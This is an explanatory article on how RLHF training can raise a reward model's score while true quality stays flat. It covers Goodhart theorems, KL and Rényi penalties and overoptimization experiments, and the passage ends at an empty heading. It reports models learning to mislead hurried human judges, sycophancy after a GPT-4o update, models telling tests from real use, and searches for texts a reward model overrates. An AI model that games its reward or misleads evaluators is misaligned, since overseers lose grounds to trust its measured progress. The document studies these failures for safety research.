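# Rising proxy scores with flat true utility as a source of false assurance

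## What are a proxy score, true utility and false assurance?

A proxy score is a number that stands in for a quality people care about but cannot easily measure. Schools use exam results as a proxy for learning, and hospitals use waiting times as a proxy for good care. Developers of AI systems train a system to raise its proxy score, then use the same score to judge whether the training worked. The system's true utility is the quality that the score stands in for. When the score rises but true utility does not, the system is no better than it was before training. False assurance is the unwarranted confidence that developers may then have in the system because its score rose.

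A faulty score can do direct harm by training a system to behave badly. False assurance does harm indirectly, because people who think the system has improved may release it too soon or watch it less closely. This can happen even if the system is no worse than before.

### Training against a score

Much of the research on this problem concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for fitting a language model to human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic steps. Developers first train a raw text predictor on examples of questions and good answers so that it can follow instructions. They then collect human judgements, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and fit a second model to those choices. This reward model can score any new answer with a single number. In the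 last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of the human judges, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

Researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers. The base policy is the model as it stood before the last step. (Engineers also say "base model" for the raw text predictor, which is something else.)

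RLHF is now one of several stages of training. For mathematics and programming, developers also train models on rewards based on automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. They still use learned reward models for qualities that are hard to check this way, like tone and tact.

Suppose a laboratory wants its assistant to be honest, meaning that it claims only what it has grounds for and admits what it does not know. Nobody can verify this for every answer, so the laboratory asks raters which of two answers seems more honest, fits a reward model to their choices, and trains the assistant to score higher on that model. The average score rises from 5 to 8, and the laboratory accurately reports the rise as the result of its honesty training.

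Researchers sometimes use reinforcement learning to train for honesty with a firmer standard than the imagined laboratory's. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) used logic problems, some of which had no answer, so the researchers knew in advance that an honest model would solve the solvable problems and decline the rest. The imagined laboratory has no answer key, and its raters judge answers by how honest they sound. A few phrases of modest doubt can make an answer sound honest even if the doubt is attached to the wrong claims.

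### Score, utility and error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy score as U, true utility as V and the difference between them, the error, as X:

U = V + X

For the laboratory, V is how honest an answer is, U is the reward model's score, and X is the error in that score, which includes a bonus for sounding modest. The laboratory sees only that average U rose from 5 to 8 during training. If average V was 4 both before and after, then average X rose from 1 to 4, and the whole three-point rise in U is error.

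The equation holds for any score, so what matters is how the error X varies from answer to answer and whether it changes with true utility V. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the mildest case, in which the error is the same constant for every answer. Such a score is wrong for every answer but does no damage, because it ranks answers exactly as true utility would.

Developers know that reward models err, so they rarely maximize the score alone. The usual aim is to find the policy π that makes the following as large as possible:

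E[U(π)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base policy π₀, and β sets its strength: a large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small one leaves more room to chase the score. KL divergence, the quantity in the penalty, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each possible answer x, take the logarithm of its new probability P(x) divided by its old probability Q(x), then average over the answers the new policy gives:

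KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the laboratory's base policy opened 1% of its answers with an admission of doubt, and the trained policy opens 50% that way but is otherwise unchanged, the divergence is about 1.6 nats.

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a penalty of this kind. The reasoning, as Kwa and colleagues describe it, is that a reward model should make only small errors on answers like those it learned from, so a policy that stays near them gets trustworthy corrections. However, KL divergence measures only how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and doesn't measure how wrong the score is for the answers that have become more likely.

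How much the penalty protects therefore depends on the tails of the error, that is, on how often extreme errors occur. Adult height is light-tailed, since most people are within a foot of the average and nobody is three times as tall as the average. Wealth is heavy-tailed, since a few people own many thousands of times what a typical person owns. If two randomly chosen men have a combined height of thirteen feet, both are probably very tall. If two randomly chosen people have a combined fortune of a billion dollars, one of them almost certainly has nearly all of it, and the other probably has ordinary wealth. The same reasoning applies to a score that is the sum of true utility and error. When the error is much heavier-tailed than the utility, an extremely high score is most likely nearly all error.

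A quantity is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the probability that it exceeds x, multiplied by e^(tx), grows without limit as x grows. This means that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A quantity that is not heavy-tailed is light-tailed.

Goodhart's law is the general warning about proxies. Kwa and colleagues quote Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's original remark, which Lambert also quotes, was about statistical regularities that break down once someone uses them for control.

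### What a rising score can mean

Goodhart's law doesn't specify whether true utility will rise with the proxy score, stay flat or fall. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the regime benign Goodhart when hard optimization is useful, weak Goodhart when it is useless, and strong Goodhart when it is harmful. The paper attributes the difference mainly to how heavy the tail of the error's distribution is compared with the goal's.

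*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of the harmful kind. A model gives one of three answers to a prompt. Two are common, with probability 0.49 each and true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has probability 0.02 and an acceptability of only 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest score. On the model's ordinary output, the score looks sound because the better of the two common answers scores higher than the other and the third answer rarely appears. The average acceptability of this output is 0.743. Under hard enough optimization, the model gives the third answer almost every time, and average acceptability falls towards 0.4 while the average score keeps rising.

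If the third answer's acceptability is 0.75 instead of 0.4, the starting average is also 0.75, and the same process leaves true utility exactly where it began. A flat result requires a coincidence in an example this small, but not when the error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with heavy-tailed error, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy scores but no more true utility than the base policy. They named this result catastrophic Goodhart.

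The outcome can also change during a single training run. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. The gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined, a pattern researchers call overoptimization. Two versions of a model on either side of the peak can therefore have the same true utility but quite different proxy scores. A developer who compared only those two scores would see progress where there was none, although true utility rose and then fell between them. In other cases the curve may level off instead of declining, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The model is then better than the base policy, and only the last part of the rise in its proxy score brings no gain in true utility. "Flat" therefore has to mean that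 true utility is the same for the two systems whose scores someone is comparing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured something close to the flat outcome with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer reading questions and write programs, and asked people under time pressure to judge whether the results were correct. After RLHF, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, depending on the task and reward, but the share that was correct barely changed. The experiment distinguishes the correctness of an answer, the approval of hurried raters and the reward used in training. Approval is itself a proxy for correctness, so if the honesty laboratory checks its reward model against a new group of similar raters, it is checking one proxy against another.

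Indirect harm is easiest to isolate when true utility stays flat, because the model is as good as it was before and any harm must come from what people believe about it. When true utility falls, the training has already damaged the model, which someone may notice.

### Confidence without grounds

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a draft international standard on vocabulary, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". False assurance is confidence in such a claim without grounds that justify it.

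The definition ties assurance to a particular claim, and the laboratory has two. The first is that the average score rose from 5 to 8, and the laboratory has perfect grounds for it. The second is that the assistant has become more honest, which the score supports only to the extent that the rise did not come from X. Assurance can therefore be false even when every number is correct. It can even be false when the conclusion is true, because the assistant might have become more honest for some unrelated reason, and the laboratory would still have trusted a score that was no evidence of the change. Under the draft standard, a claim should also concern an unambiguously defined property, and "honesty", as most people use the word, is not defined that clearly, unlike the reward model's average score.

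False assurance doesn't require anyone to lie. A company that knew its model was no more honest but advertised the 8 anyway would be misrepresenting the model. Its customers might have false assurance, but its engineers would not. Some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international assessment of AI risks. A model that did this to pass an honesty test would produce false assurance. But an optimizer that makes high-scoring answers more likely will produce modest-sounding answers even if the model has no plan to deceive. Wen and colleagues used ordinary reward signals and a standard training method, and the developers' intentions had nothing to do with the result.

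### From a higher score to harm

The argument that false assurance does harm has four premises:

1. Training raises the proxy score while true utility stays flat.
2. People who see the higher score read it as progress.
3. That belief changes what they decide.
4. The changed decisions cause harm that would not otherwise have happened.

Any of these premises can fail even if the earlier ones hold. The laboratory's staff may have seen enough reward models to treat the 8 only as a sign that the optimizer ran. They may believe the progress is real, but competition may have already set the release date. Or they may release the assistant early and find that its unchanged level of honesty is good enough for its purpose. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance of all four being true would be only about 41 percent, even though each step is likely.

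Research on how the field works gives some support to the second and third premises. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that benchmark scores can become the de facto justification for deploying a system. It uses the term "evaluation deception" for treating a narrow test result as evidence of broader safety, although this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A developer might also build the score into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a slower effect, in which benchmarks shape what counts as progress and methods that score well attract further work. On that account, the laboratory's honesty method would also receive funding the following year. Both works offer arguments, but neither measures how often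 a score has changed a decision.

OpenAI described such a decision in some detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users and fed their doubts and anger. The training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The pre-release evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results, released the update, and later described this as "the wrong call". The case is an imperfect match for the first premise, because the model had become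 more sycophantic rather than just failing to improve. It fits the later premises better, because people took good numbers as a sign of a better model and released it on that basis, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone meant to mislead.

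## When does optimizing a proxy leave true utility unchanged?

The first premise, that training can raise the proxy score while true utility stays flat, can be partly established by mathematics. Kwa and colleagues proved it for heavy-tailed error by constructing a policy with both properties. The proof is easiest to follow with a numerical example of such a policy.

### A higher score at almost no cost

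Suppose the error X in the base policy's answers is always at least 1, and the probability of an error above t is t⁻³. The average error is then 1.5. Errors above 1,000 occur in one answer in a billion, and those errors average 1,500.

Now change the policy so that it gives these one-in-a-billion answers 1% of the time. Keep their odds relative to each other as they were, and scale down the probability of every other answer slightly to make room. The average error rises by about 15, because 1% of 1,500 is 15. The KL divergence depends only on the group's old probability q and its new probability p:

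KL = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With p = 0.01 and q = 10⁻⁹, the first term is about 0.16 and the second about −0.01, for a total of 0.15 nats. By comparison, the honesty laboratory's model used about 1.6 nats to learn to begin half its answers by admitting doubt.

Further out in the tail, the same gain requires an even smaller change to the policy. Errors above 1,000,000 average 1,500,000, so the average rises by 15 if only one answer in 100,000 has such an error. The last row of the table assumes that true utility V is normally distributed with unit variance under the base policy.

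| | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability of an error above t | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| New probability of an error above t | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Rise in average score | about 15 | about 15 |
| KL divergence (nats) | about 0.15 | about 0.0003 |
| Largest possible change in average V | about 0.55 | about 0.024 |

In general, one can choose any number c and give the answers beyond t a total probability of c/t. Each of them exceeds t, so the average rises by at least about c. (Here c is 10, and the gain is 15 because errors beyond t average 1.5 times t.) The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/q). For a heavy-tailed quantity, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. This is Theorem 1 of the paper: for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

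The trick fails if the error has an exponential tail. If the probability of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ, then log(1/q) would equal t, and a gain of about 10 would require close to 10 nats no matter how far into the tail the policy went.

Theorem 3 shows that a language model can produce the required distribution over whole answers even though it writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Because each step only adds a token to the text and the reward model scores only the finished text, one can multiply the probability of every complete answer by a factor that depends only on its score, then work backwards to the token probabilities that generate those answers. The KL divergence between the original and reweighted distributions of answers is then the same as the divergence between their distributions of scores.

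True utility, V, cannot rise along with the proxy score. If V is normal with unit variance, changing its average by δ requires a KL divergence of at least δ²/2 nats, so a policy can change average V by at most √(2·KL). This bound gives the 0.55 and 0.024 in the table. Theorem 2 shows that for any light-tailed V, the gain in average utility goes to zero as the KL divergence goes to zero.

Neither half of this argument assumes anything about how error and utility are related. If V is normal, a tight KL limit keeps average true utility from rising or falling much. (If V had a heavy lower tail, disastrous answers could still lower the average, and Kwa and colleagues conclude only that utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's.) The KL limit doesn't bound a score with heavy-tailed error, so the score can rise while true utility stays roughly flat, the combination required for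 false assurance.

### Why the usual penalty has no best policy

Developers normally maximize the average score minus β times the KL divergence. When that objective has a best policy, it takes a simple form called an exponential tilt:

π(x) = π₀(x) · e^(U(x)/β) / Z

Every extra β points of score multiply an answer's probability by e, relative to the other answers. Z is the average of e^(U/β) under the base policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the score is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every β, so no such policy exists and the objective has no maximum. Even with a penalty as strong as β = 100, the policy in the right-hand column of the table gains 15 points of score and incurs a penalty of 0.03, and a larger c would gain more.

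The tilt can work well when tails are light. Suppose V and X are independent and normal, with variances of 1 and 4. The best policy then raises average V by 1/β and average X by 4/β. At β = 1 the score rises by 5 points, of which 1 comes from V, and at β = 0.1 it rises by 50, of which 10 come from V. True utility rises in both cases, although the score overstates the gain by a factor of five.

If V and X are independent, the training improves V exactly as much as optimizing V directly with the same penalty would. This is because e^(U/β) equals e^(V/β) times e^(X/β), and under independence the second factor has no effect on V. Weakening the penalty then pushes average utility as high as V can go.

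According to Theorem 4, average V grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided that V and X are light-tailed and V has no upper bound. The printed theorem omits independence, which the paper's later discussion lists as a requirement. The theorem also needs tails lighter than every exponential. If the score's tail falls off like e⁻ˣ, which still counts as light, Z is finite only when β is greater than 1, and there is no best policy for smaller values of β.

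### Selecting high scores instead of training for them

Kwa and colleagues also studied a simpler model of optimization: keep only the answers whose score is at least t, and ask what their average utility is as t rises. Theorem 5 gives conditions under which it returns to the base policy's average:

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

Here X and V must be independent, and X must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. Subexponential means that when the sum of two independent draws of X is very large, one draw almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. V's tail must also be lighter than X's by more than a factor of t.

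To see why, take the running example with t = 100 and an independent normal V. An answer of average quality needs an error of 100 to pass. One with V = 1 needs an error of 99, but errors above 99 are only 3% more common than errors above 100, so better answers are barely more likely to pass. Because V is normal, it practically never reaches 100 by itself. Few answers pass by combining a fairly large V with a fairly large X, because a single extreme error is much more likely. The answers that pass are therefore of ordinary quality and have enormous errors.

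Moderate selection does help in this example. Average V among the answers that pass is about 1.3 at a threshold of 3, but falls to 0.3 at 10 and 0.03 at 100. If a developer kept raising the threshold, the score would keep climbing, but most of the early gain in V would disappear.

Theorem 6 shows that average utility grows without limit as the threshold rises if the error X is independent of V and has a tail that falls faster than any exponential, and V has a finite average and no upper bound. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the 2023 post that the paper grew out of, places the boundary between this case and the unfavourable one at the exponential, at least for tails that fall roughly like e^(−x^c). Average utility returns to its starting value if c is below 1 and grows without limit if c is above 1. The post also points out that a heavy-tailed error does no harm if V's tail is heavier still,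 because selection then finds real quality and the average error returns to its starting value. The outcome therefore depends on which of the two has the heavier tail.

The post's appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, shows that if V and the error are independent, selecting for a high score never lowers the average V. For any fixed error, raising the threshold on the score also raises the threshold on V, and discarding the lowest values of V can't reduce its average.

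One reader of the post therefore objected to the word "catastrophic". The reader argued that ending up where one started isn't very bad, and that a company like OpenAI might take the result as proof that the worst case is harmless and proceed at full speed. The authors replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses one skill while learning another. They added that if an alignment method yields no more utility than the base model had, the model is no more aligned than before, which is a bad outcome for a company relying on the method. A company that reacted as the reader feared would be taking false assurance from the theorem itself. It would also be misreading the theorem, because the guarantee of no harm depends on independence.

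### What a training run would have to find

The theorems prove that policies with high scores and flat utility exist, but not that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues describe these policies as one family of high-scoring policies among others, and say that the result of maximizing the usual objective depends on the details of training. They think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow without limit, in which case true utility might grow too.

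The policies in the table that stay closest to the base policy may be hard to reach in practice, because they rely on the rarest answers, and a model trained on its own samples has to produce an answer before it can be rewarded for it. A run that sampled ten million answers from the base policy would have about a 1% chance of including one with an error above 1,000, and practically no chance of including one with an error above 1,000,000. Training can still reach such answers in steps if answers with large errors resemble those with slightly smaller ones, since each step makes the next more likely. The theorems don't show how often that happens.

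No language model meets the conditions exactly, because a model with a limited text length can produce only finitely many answers. Its scores therefore have a maximum, and a distribution with a maximum can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range. If the largest error in the running example were 10,000, the policy at 0.15 nats would still gain nearly 15 points, but the policy at 0.0003 nats would be impossible.

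Developers can block the effect by capping the score of each individual answer. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the average can rise by at most √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats allows a rise of no more than about 0.012. According to Kwa and colleagues, applying a function that levels off to the average instead makes matters worse, because once the average is high, raising it further gains little, and optimization then favors reducing the KL divergence towards zero, which returns true utility to its starting point.

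Capping a proxy score can create new problems. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If its reward is bounded, the program has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. In Atari games, however, researchers routinely clip score changes to between −1 and 1 without adverse effects. Even a capped score can rise while true utility ends where it began, as could happen with the three-answer model in the previous section.

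Holding the KL divergence at a fixed target, which some developers do by adjusting β during training, seems less promising. Kwa and colleagues think utility would probably stay near its starting level. In their toy model, a system can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the score and how extreme those exploits are. Suppose it exploits the score in 1% of answers, which raises its average score by 15 points, and has also used some of the permitted divergence to improve quality by half a point. To make its exploits more extreme, it must reduce divergence elsewhere. Exploiting 10% less often would lower its average score by 1.5 points, whereas giving up all the added quality would lower it by half a point, so optimization favours giving up the quality.

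### When the error depends on quality

Theorems 4, 5 and 6 assume that error is independent of true utility, and Kwa and colleagues accept that this seems to be violated in practice. A reviewer of the 2023 post called the assumption implausible. People usually worry about Goodhart's law, the reviewer wrote, because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. The resulting errors don't resemble random noise added to the truth. For example, smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world containing far more lifelike dummies than humans. An expert's opinion of a research proposal means little if the proposal is expertly manipulative.

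*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) names the two kinds of failure at issue. In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. In extremal Goodhart, very high scores occur under unusual conditions, where the ordinary relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The post's reply says that the aim was to study the regressional kind, which led to the assumption of independence, and that the extremal kind is more important overall.

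They also expected similar results to hold under weaker assumptions. One of them suggested that it might be enough for the error to be light-tailed at every level of V. A counterexample, which the paper repeats in a footnote, shows that it isn't. Suppose V is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is then light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V. If the same normal error applied at every level, strong selection would raise V without limit. Here it doesn't, because answers with V above 1 no longer get the large positive errors they would need to compete with answers whose V is between −1 and 1.

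The post and the paper both give the limit of average V in this example as 0, but it is 1. Among the answers scored with error, those at V = 1 need the smallest error to pass a given threshold, and as the threshold rises, nearly all the answers that pass have V close to 1. The example still shows utility levelling off while the score keeps growing. A small change gives a limit of exactly zero. Suppose half of the honesty laboratory's answers are of exactly average honesty, V = 0, and the reward model scores them with a normal error of variance 4. The other half vary in honesty with unit variance, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The first half's scores are more spread out, so nearly all of the highest scores come from that half. Selecting answers that score above 2 raises average honesty by about 0.3, but selecting those above 4 raises it by only 0.006.

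Training with a KL penalty has the same result. At β = 0.5, the best policy in this example raises the average score from 0 to about 8 but average honesty by only about 0.005. The example meets every condition in the printed statement of Theorem 4, and utility still fails to grow, so the missing assumption is essential. Utility can therefore stay flat without heavy tails. It is enough that the score is least reliable for answers of average quality.

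When the error depends on true utility V, optimizing the proxy can also lower V. The appendix describes an error that is unbiased but grows rapidly as V falls, and is equally likely to be an overestimate or an underestimate. Strong selection then picks terrible answers that the proxy overestimates, and their average utility is below that of a random answer.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error in real reward models depends on true utility. The reward models they measured appeared light-tailed, which should rule out overoptimization if error is independent, but an earlier experiment with small reward models had found overoptimization. They think dependence explains the discrepancy, though they allow that the reward models in that experiment may have had heavier tails than the ones they measured.

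### Strong, weak and benign Goodhart

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, tried to sort the possible outcomes without assuming independence. They too model optimization as raising a threshold on the score, and they define four outcomes by what happens above it:

- No Goodhart: the score stays positively correlated with V, and average V goes to its maximum.
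- Benign Goodhart: the correlation goes to zero, but average V still goes to its maximum.
- Weak Goodhart: average V stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong Goodhart: average V goes to its minimum.

A flat result falls under weak Goodhart, but so does a system that improves for a while and then levels off.

Their first case has V and X jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Above a high threshold m, average V is approximately

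(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

With a = 1, b = 4 and no covariance, on average a fifth of the score is true utility, as it was under the KL penalty. The outcome is benign. Answers that score above 10 have an average utility of about 2, even though the correlation between score and utility among them is only about 0.1. A developer who looked only at these answers could see that the score barely ranks them by utility and wrongly conclude that optimization had achieved nothing.

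Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that when both quantities are light-tailed, dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect. That holds for their normal case if, as they assume, V varies more than the error. It doesn't hold for light tails in general, as the example with perfectly scored and badly scored answers shows, or for normal variables once the error varies more than V. If a = 1 and b = 4 as before but the covariance is −1, each extra point of real honesty makes the raters' error one point less favourable on average, perhaps because honest answers sound less certain. The numerator a + c is then zero, so the score contains no information about V, and no amount of selection on it changes average honesty. At a covariance of −1.5, average honesty falls by a quarter of a point for every point the threshold rises.

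Their second case combines a light-tailed V, which can't go below zero and averages 1, with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when V is smallest. The result is strong Goodhart, and in one version V averages only about 0.001 among answers scoring above 30. Within this family of examples, average V fell faster when the error had a lighter tail, because a given error then goes with a smaller V. The outcome therefore depends on which kind of answer gets the large errors as well as on how heavy the tail is.

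*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses formal results like these to argue that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default under heavy optimization, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. The theorems alone can't establish this, because they give the outcome for a stated relationship between error and utility but don't show how common each relationship is among real reward models. A flat result under heavy optimization also requires particular conditions, such as independent heavy-tailed error or an error concentrated on average answers. It depends much less on such conditions when the KL divergence is small, because a light-tailed V can then hardly change, whatever its relationship to the error, while the score can still rise.

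### Replacing the KL penalty

KL divergence lets extreme scores through because it averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. Making an answer ten million times more likely adds only 16 to that average if the policy always gives it, and 0.16 if it gives it 1% of the time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose using Rényi divergence instead, a family of measures that penalize large ratios more severely. The version of order 2 averages the ratio itself and takes the logarithm afterwards:

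D₂(P ‖ Q) = log Σ P(x) · (P(x) / Q(x))

For the two policies in the table, this measure is about 11.5 nats at t = 1,000 and 18.4 at t = 1,000,000. Getting the same gain from further out in the tail increases this measure, whereas it reduced the KL divergence.

The best policy changes as well. At order 2, it gives no probability to answers below some threshold score and reweights the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it, so an answer's probability grows linearly with its score rather than exponentially. Zhang and colleagues proved that for a fixed Rényi budget the average score can rise only by a finite amount. Their proof covers tails that fall at least as fast as e^(−(x/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ, which includes many heavy-tailed distributions but not the t⁻³ of the running example. For that case, a standard inequality at order 2 limits the change in any average to its standard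 deviation times √(e^D₂ − 1). With a Rényi budget of 0.15 nats, the error in the example can add at most about 0.35 points to the score, compared with 15 for the same amount of KL divergence.

A related bound applies to sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This method's Rényi divergence is only about log n, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that it doesn't suffer from severe catastrophic Goodhart under the same tail conditions.

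All these bounds limit only the proxy score. They prevent a huge rise in the score with no gain in true utility, but they leave open whether a smaller rise brings any gain. In the normal example with a covariance of −1, the score is independent of honesty, so every method that reweights answers by score alone leaves average honesty unchanged, whichever divergence limits it. Zhang and colleagues found that higher-order Rényi penalties improved the agreement between the proxy and a "gold" reward, compared with a KL penalty, in experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on a reward model. This is some evidence of a real benefit in those settings, but the benefit doesn't follow from the theorem.

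A guarantee about true utility needs an assumption about how the proxy score relates to it. In a later comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a co-author cites a 2025 result by Cassidy Laidlaw that uses such an assumption. If proxy and true reward have at least a given correlation under the base policy, and the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy (e^D₂ − 1) is limited, then the gap between the two rewards is bounded. If the score rose by more than that bound, true reward would have to rise too. The co-author considers the method restrictive in practice, because the new policy can't become exponentially more likely than the base policy to reach any state. It would probably help only where the base policy is already capable of what the developers want.

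## Has this been seen in trained language models?

In the theorems, the outcome depends on the tail of the error, so Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of two open reward models: a small one built on Pythia 1.4B (1.4 billion parameters) and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha (7 billion). Measuring the error requires knowing true utility, so they looked at the scores instead. A heavy-tailed error would normally make the score heavy-tailed too, unless extreme values of V cancelled the extreme errors, which they consider unusual.

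### The tails of two reward models

The models first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The small model's scores were close to a normal distribution and therefore light-tailed. Starling's were ambiguous because they included more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and one outlier suggested a heavy tail, but another test was consistent with a light one. Because random tokens are gibberish and the theorems concern the answers of a sensible base policy, Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. These scores were roughly normal, with the longer tail on the low side.

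A sample of this size can reveal some heavy tails but not others. With the t⁻³ tail of the running example, the largest of 16,000 errors would typically be nearly 30, about twenty times the average, so the tail would be hard to miss. But if a reward model gave ordinary scores to almost all texts and enormous scores to one in a million, the sample would probably contain none of the texts with enormous scores.

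To look further out, Kwa and colleagues searched for texts that Starling would overrate. Their program started from a sequence of 133 tokens and swapped tokens for 1,000 rounds, using the reward model's own gradients to guess which swaps would raise the score. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's ordinary output. Llama would write that text with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that gave it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have these costs and gains:

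KL = 0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats

Rise in average score = 0.01 · (2.2377 + 0.3329) ≈ 0.026

(The paper prints a minus sign before 0.3329, which would make the rise 0.019. Its stated result of 0.0257 is correct if the base average is negative.)

This is a very small gain for 13.35 nats. The policy in the running example gained 15 points with only 0.15 nats. With 13.35 nats, a developer could keep only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's answers, and if scores are normal, those would average nearly five standard deviations above the mean. Starling therefore showed no sign of the extreme, low-divergence exploits that catastrophic Goodhart requires. A better search might still find some, since nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible texts. The result also covers only two models, both small by current standards, and light tails don't rule out flat true utility when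 the error depends on true utility.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, seem to contradict this finding, because they report reward tails that range from light to heavy. But they use the words in a different sense. They rescale every score to lie between 0 and 1, so no distribution of scores can be heavy-tailed as Kwa and colleagues define it. They then look at how many answers come close to the maximum, and model the probability that a score is within u of the top as

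P(1 − U ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ)

A large κ means a "heavy" tail. The share of answers that score within 0.1 of the maximum is about 79% when κ is 10, 10% when κ is 1, and one in ten billion when κ is 0.1. A prompt can therefore have a heavy tail in this sense just because the reward model gives nearly every answer a high score.

Hsu and colleagues estimated κ from 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts and found that it varied widely between prompts. This variation is a reason to distrust a single measurement pooled over many prompts, but it isn't evidence that reward models make heavy-tailed errors.

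### Scores that keep rising after quality peaks

The tails describe the base policy's answers. To find out what optimization does to true utility, researchers need a second measure that the optimizer doesn't use. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the source of the "gold" reward model experiment mentioned earlier, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a gold model with 6 billion parameters as that measure. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either with reinforcement learning or by sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

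While the proxy score kept rising, the gain in gold score followed one of two curves, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence:

Best of n: d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks. The first curve returns to zero at twice the d of its peak, or four times the KL divergence. The second returns to zero at e times the d of its peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. If the fits hold that far, true utility falls back to the base policy's level at only one point, so a developer would get a flat result only by happening to stop there.

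Gao and colleagues also reported a side result that is closer to the flat case. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence from the base policy, but didn't measurably raise the gold score. A developer comparing runs with and without the penalty at the same KL divergence could have wrongly concluded that the penalty improved the model. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

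A gold reward model only stands in for true quality, so the experiment left open whether the same curve would appear with real correctness. Hsu and colleagues tested this on school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check the answer. They used three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models, sampled between 1 and 1,024 answers per question, and kept the answer with the highest proxy score. Accuracy rose at first, then typically fell as the number of samples grew, while the proxy score continued to rise. Choosing the best of 1,024 answers uses at most about 5.9 nats of KL divergence, so the decline can happen without extreme optimization.

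They also tested a more cautious rule, which makes an answer more likely only in proportion to its score. It avoided the decline but stopped improving early on both measures. Their own method adjusts its caution to each prompt's κ and reached higher accuracy than the cautious rule without the later fall. All these methods select among a model's answers without changing the model, so the results are evidence about which answers reward models score highly, not about the effects of training.

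### The dispute over misled judges

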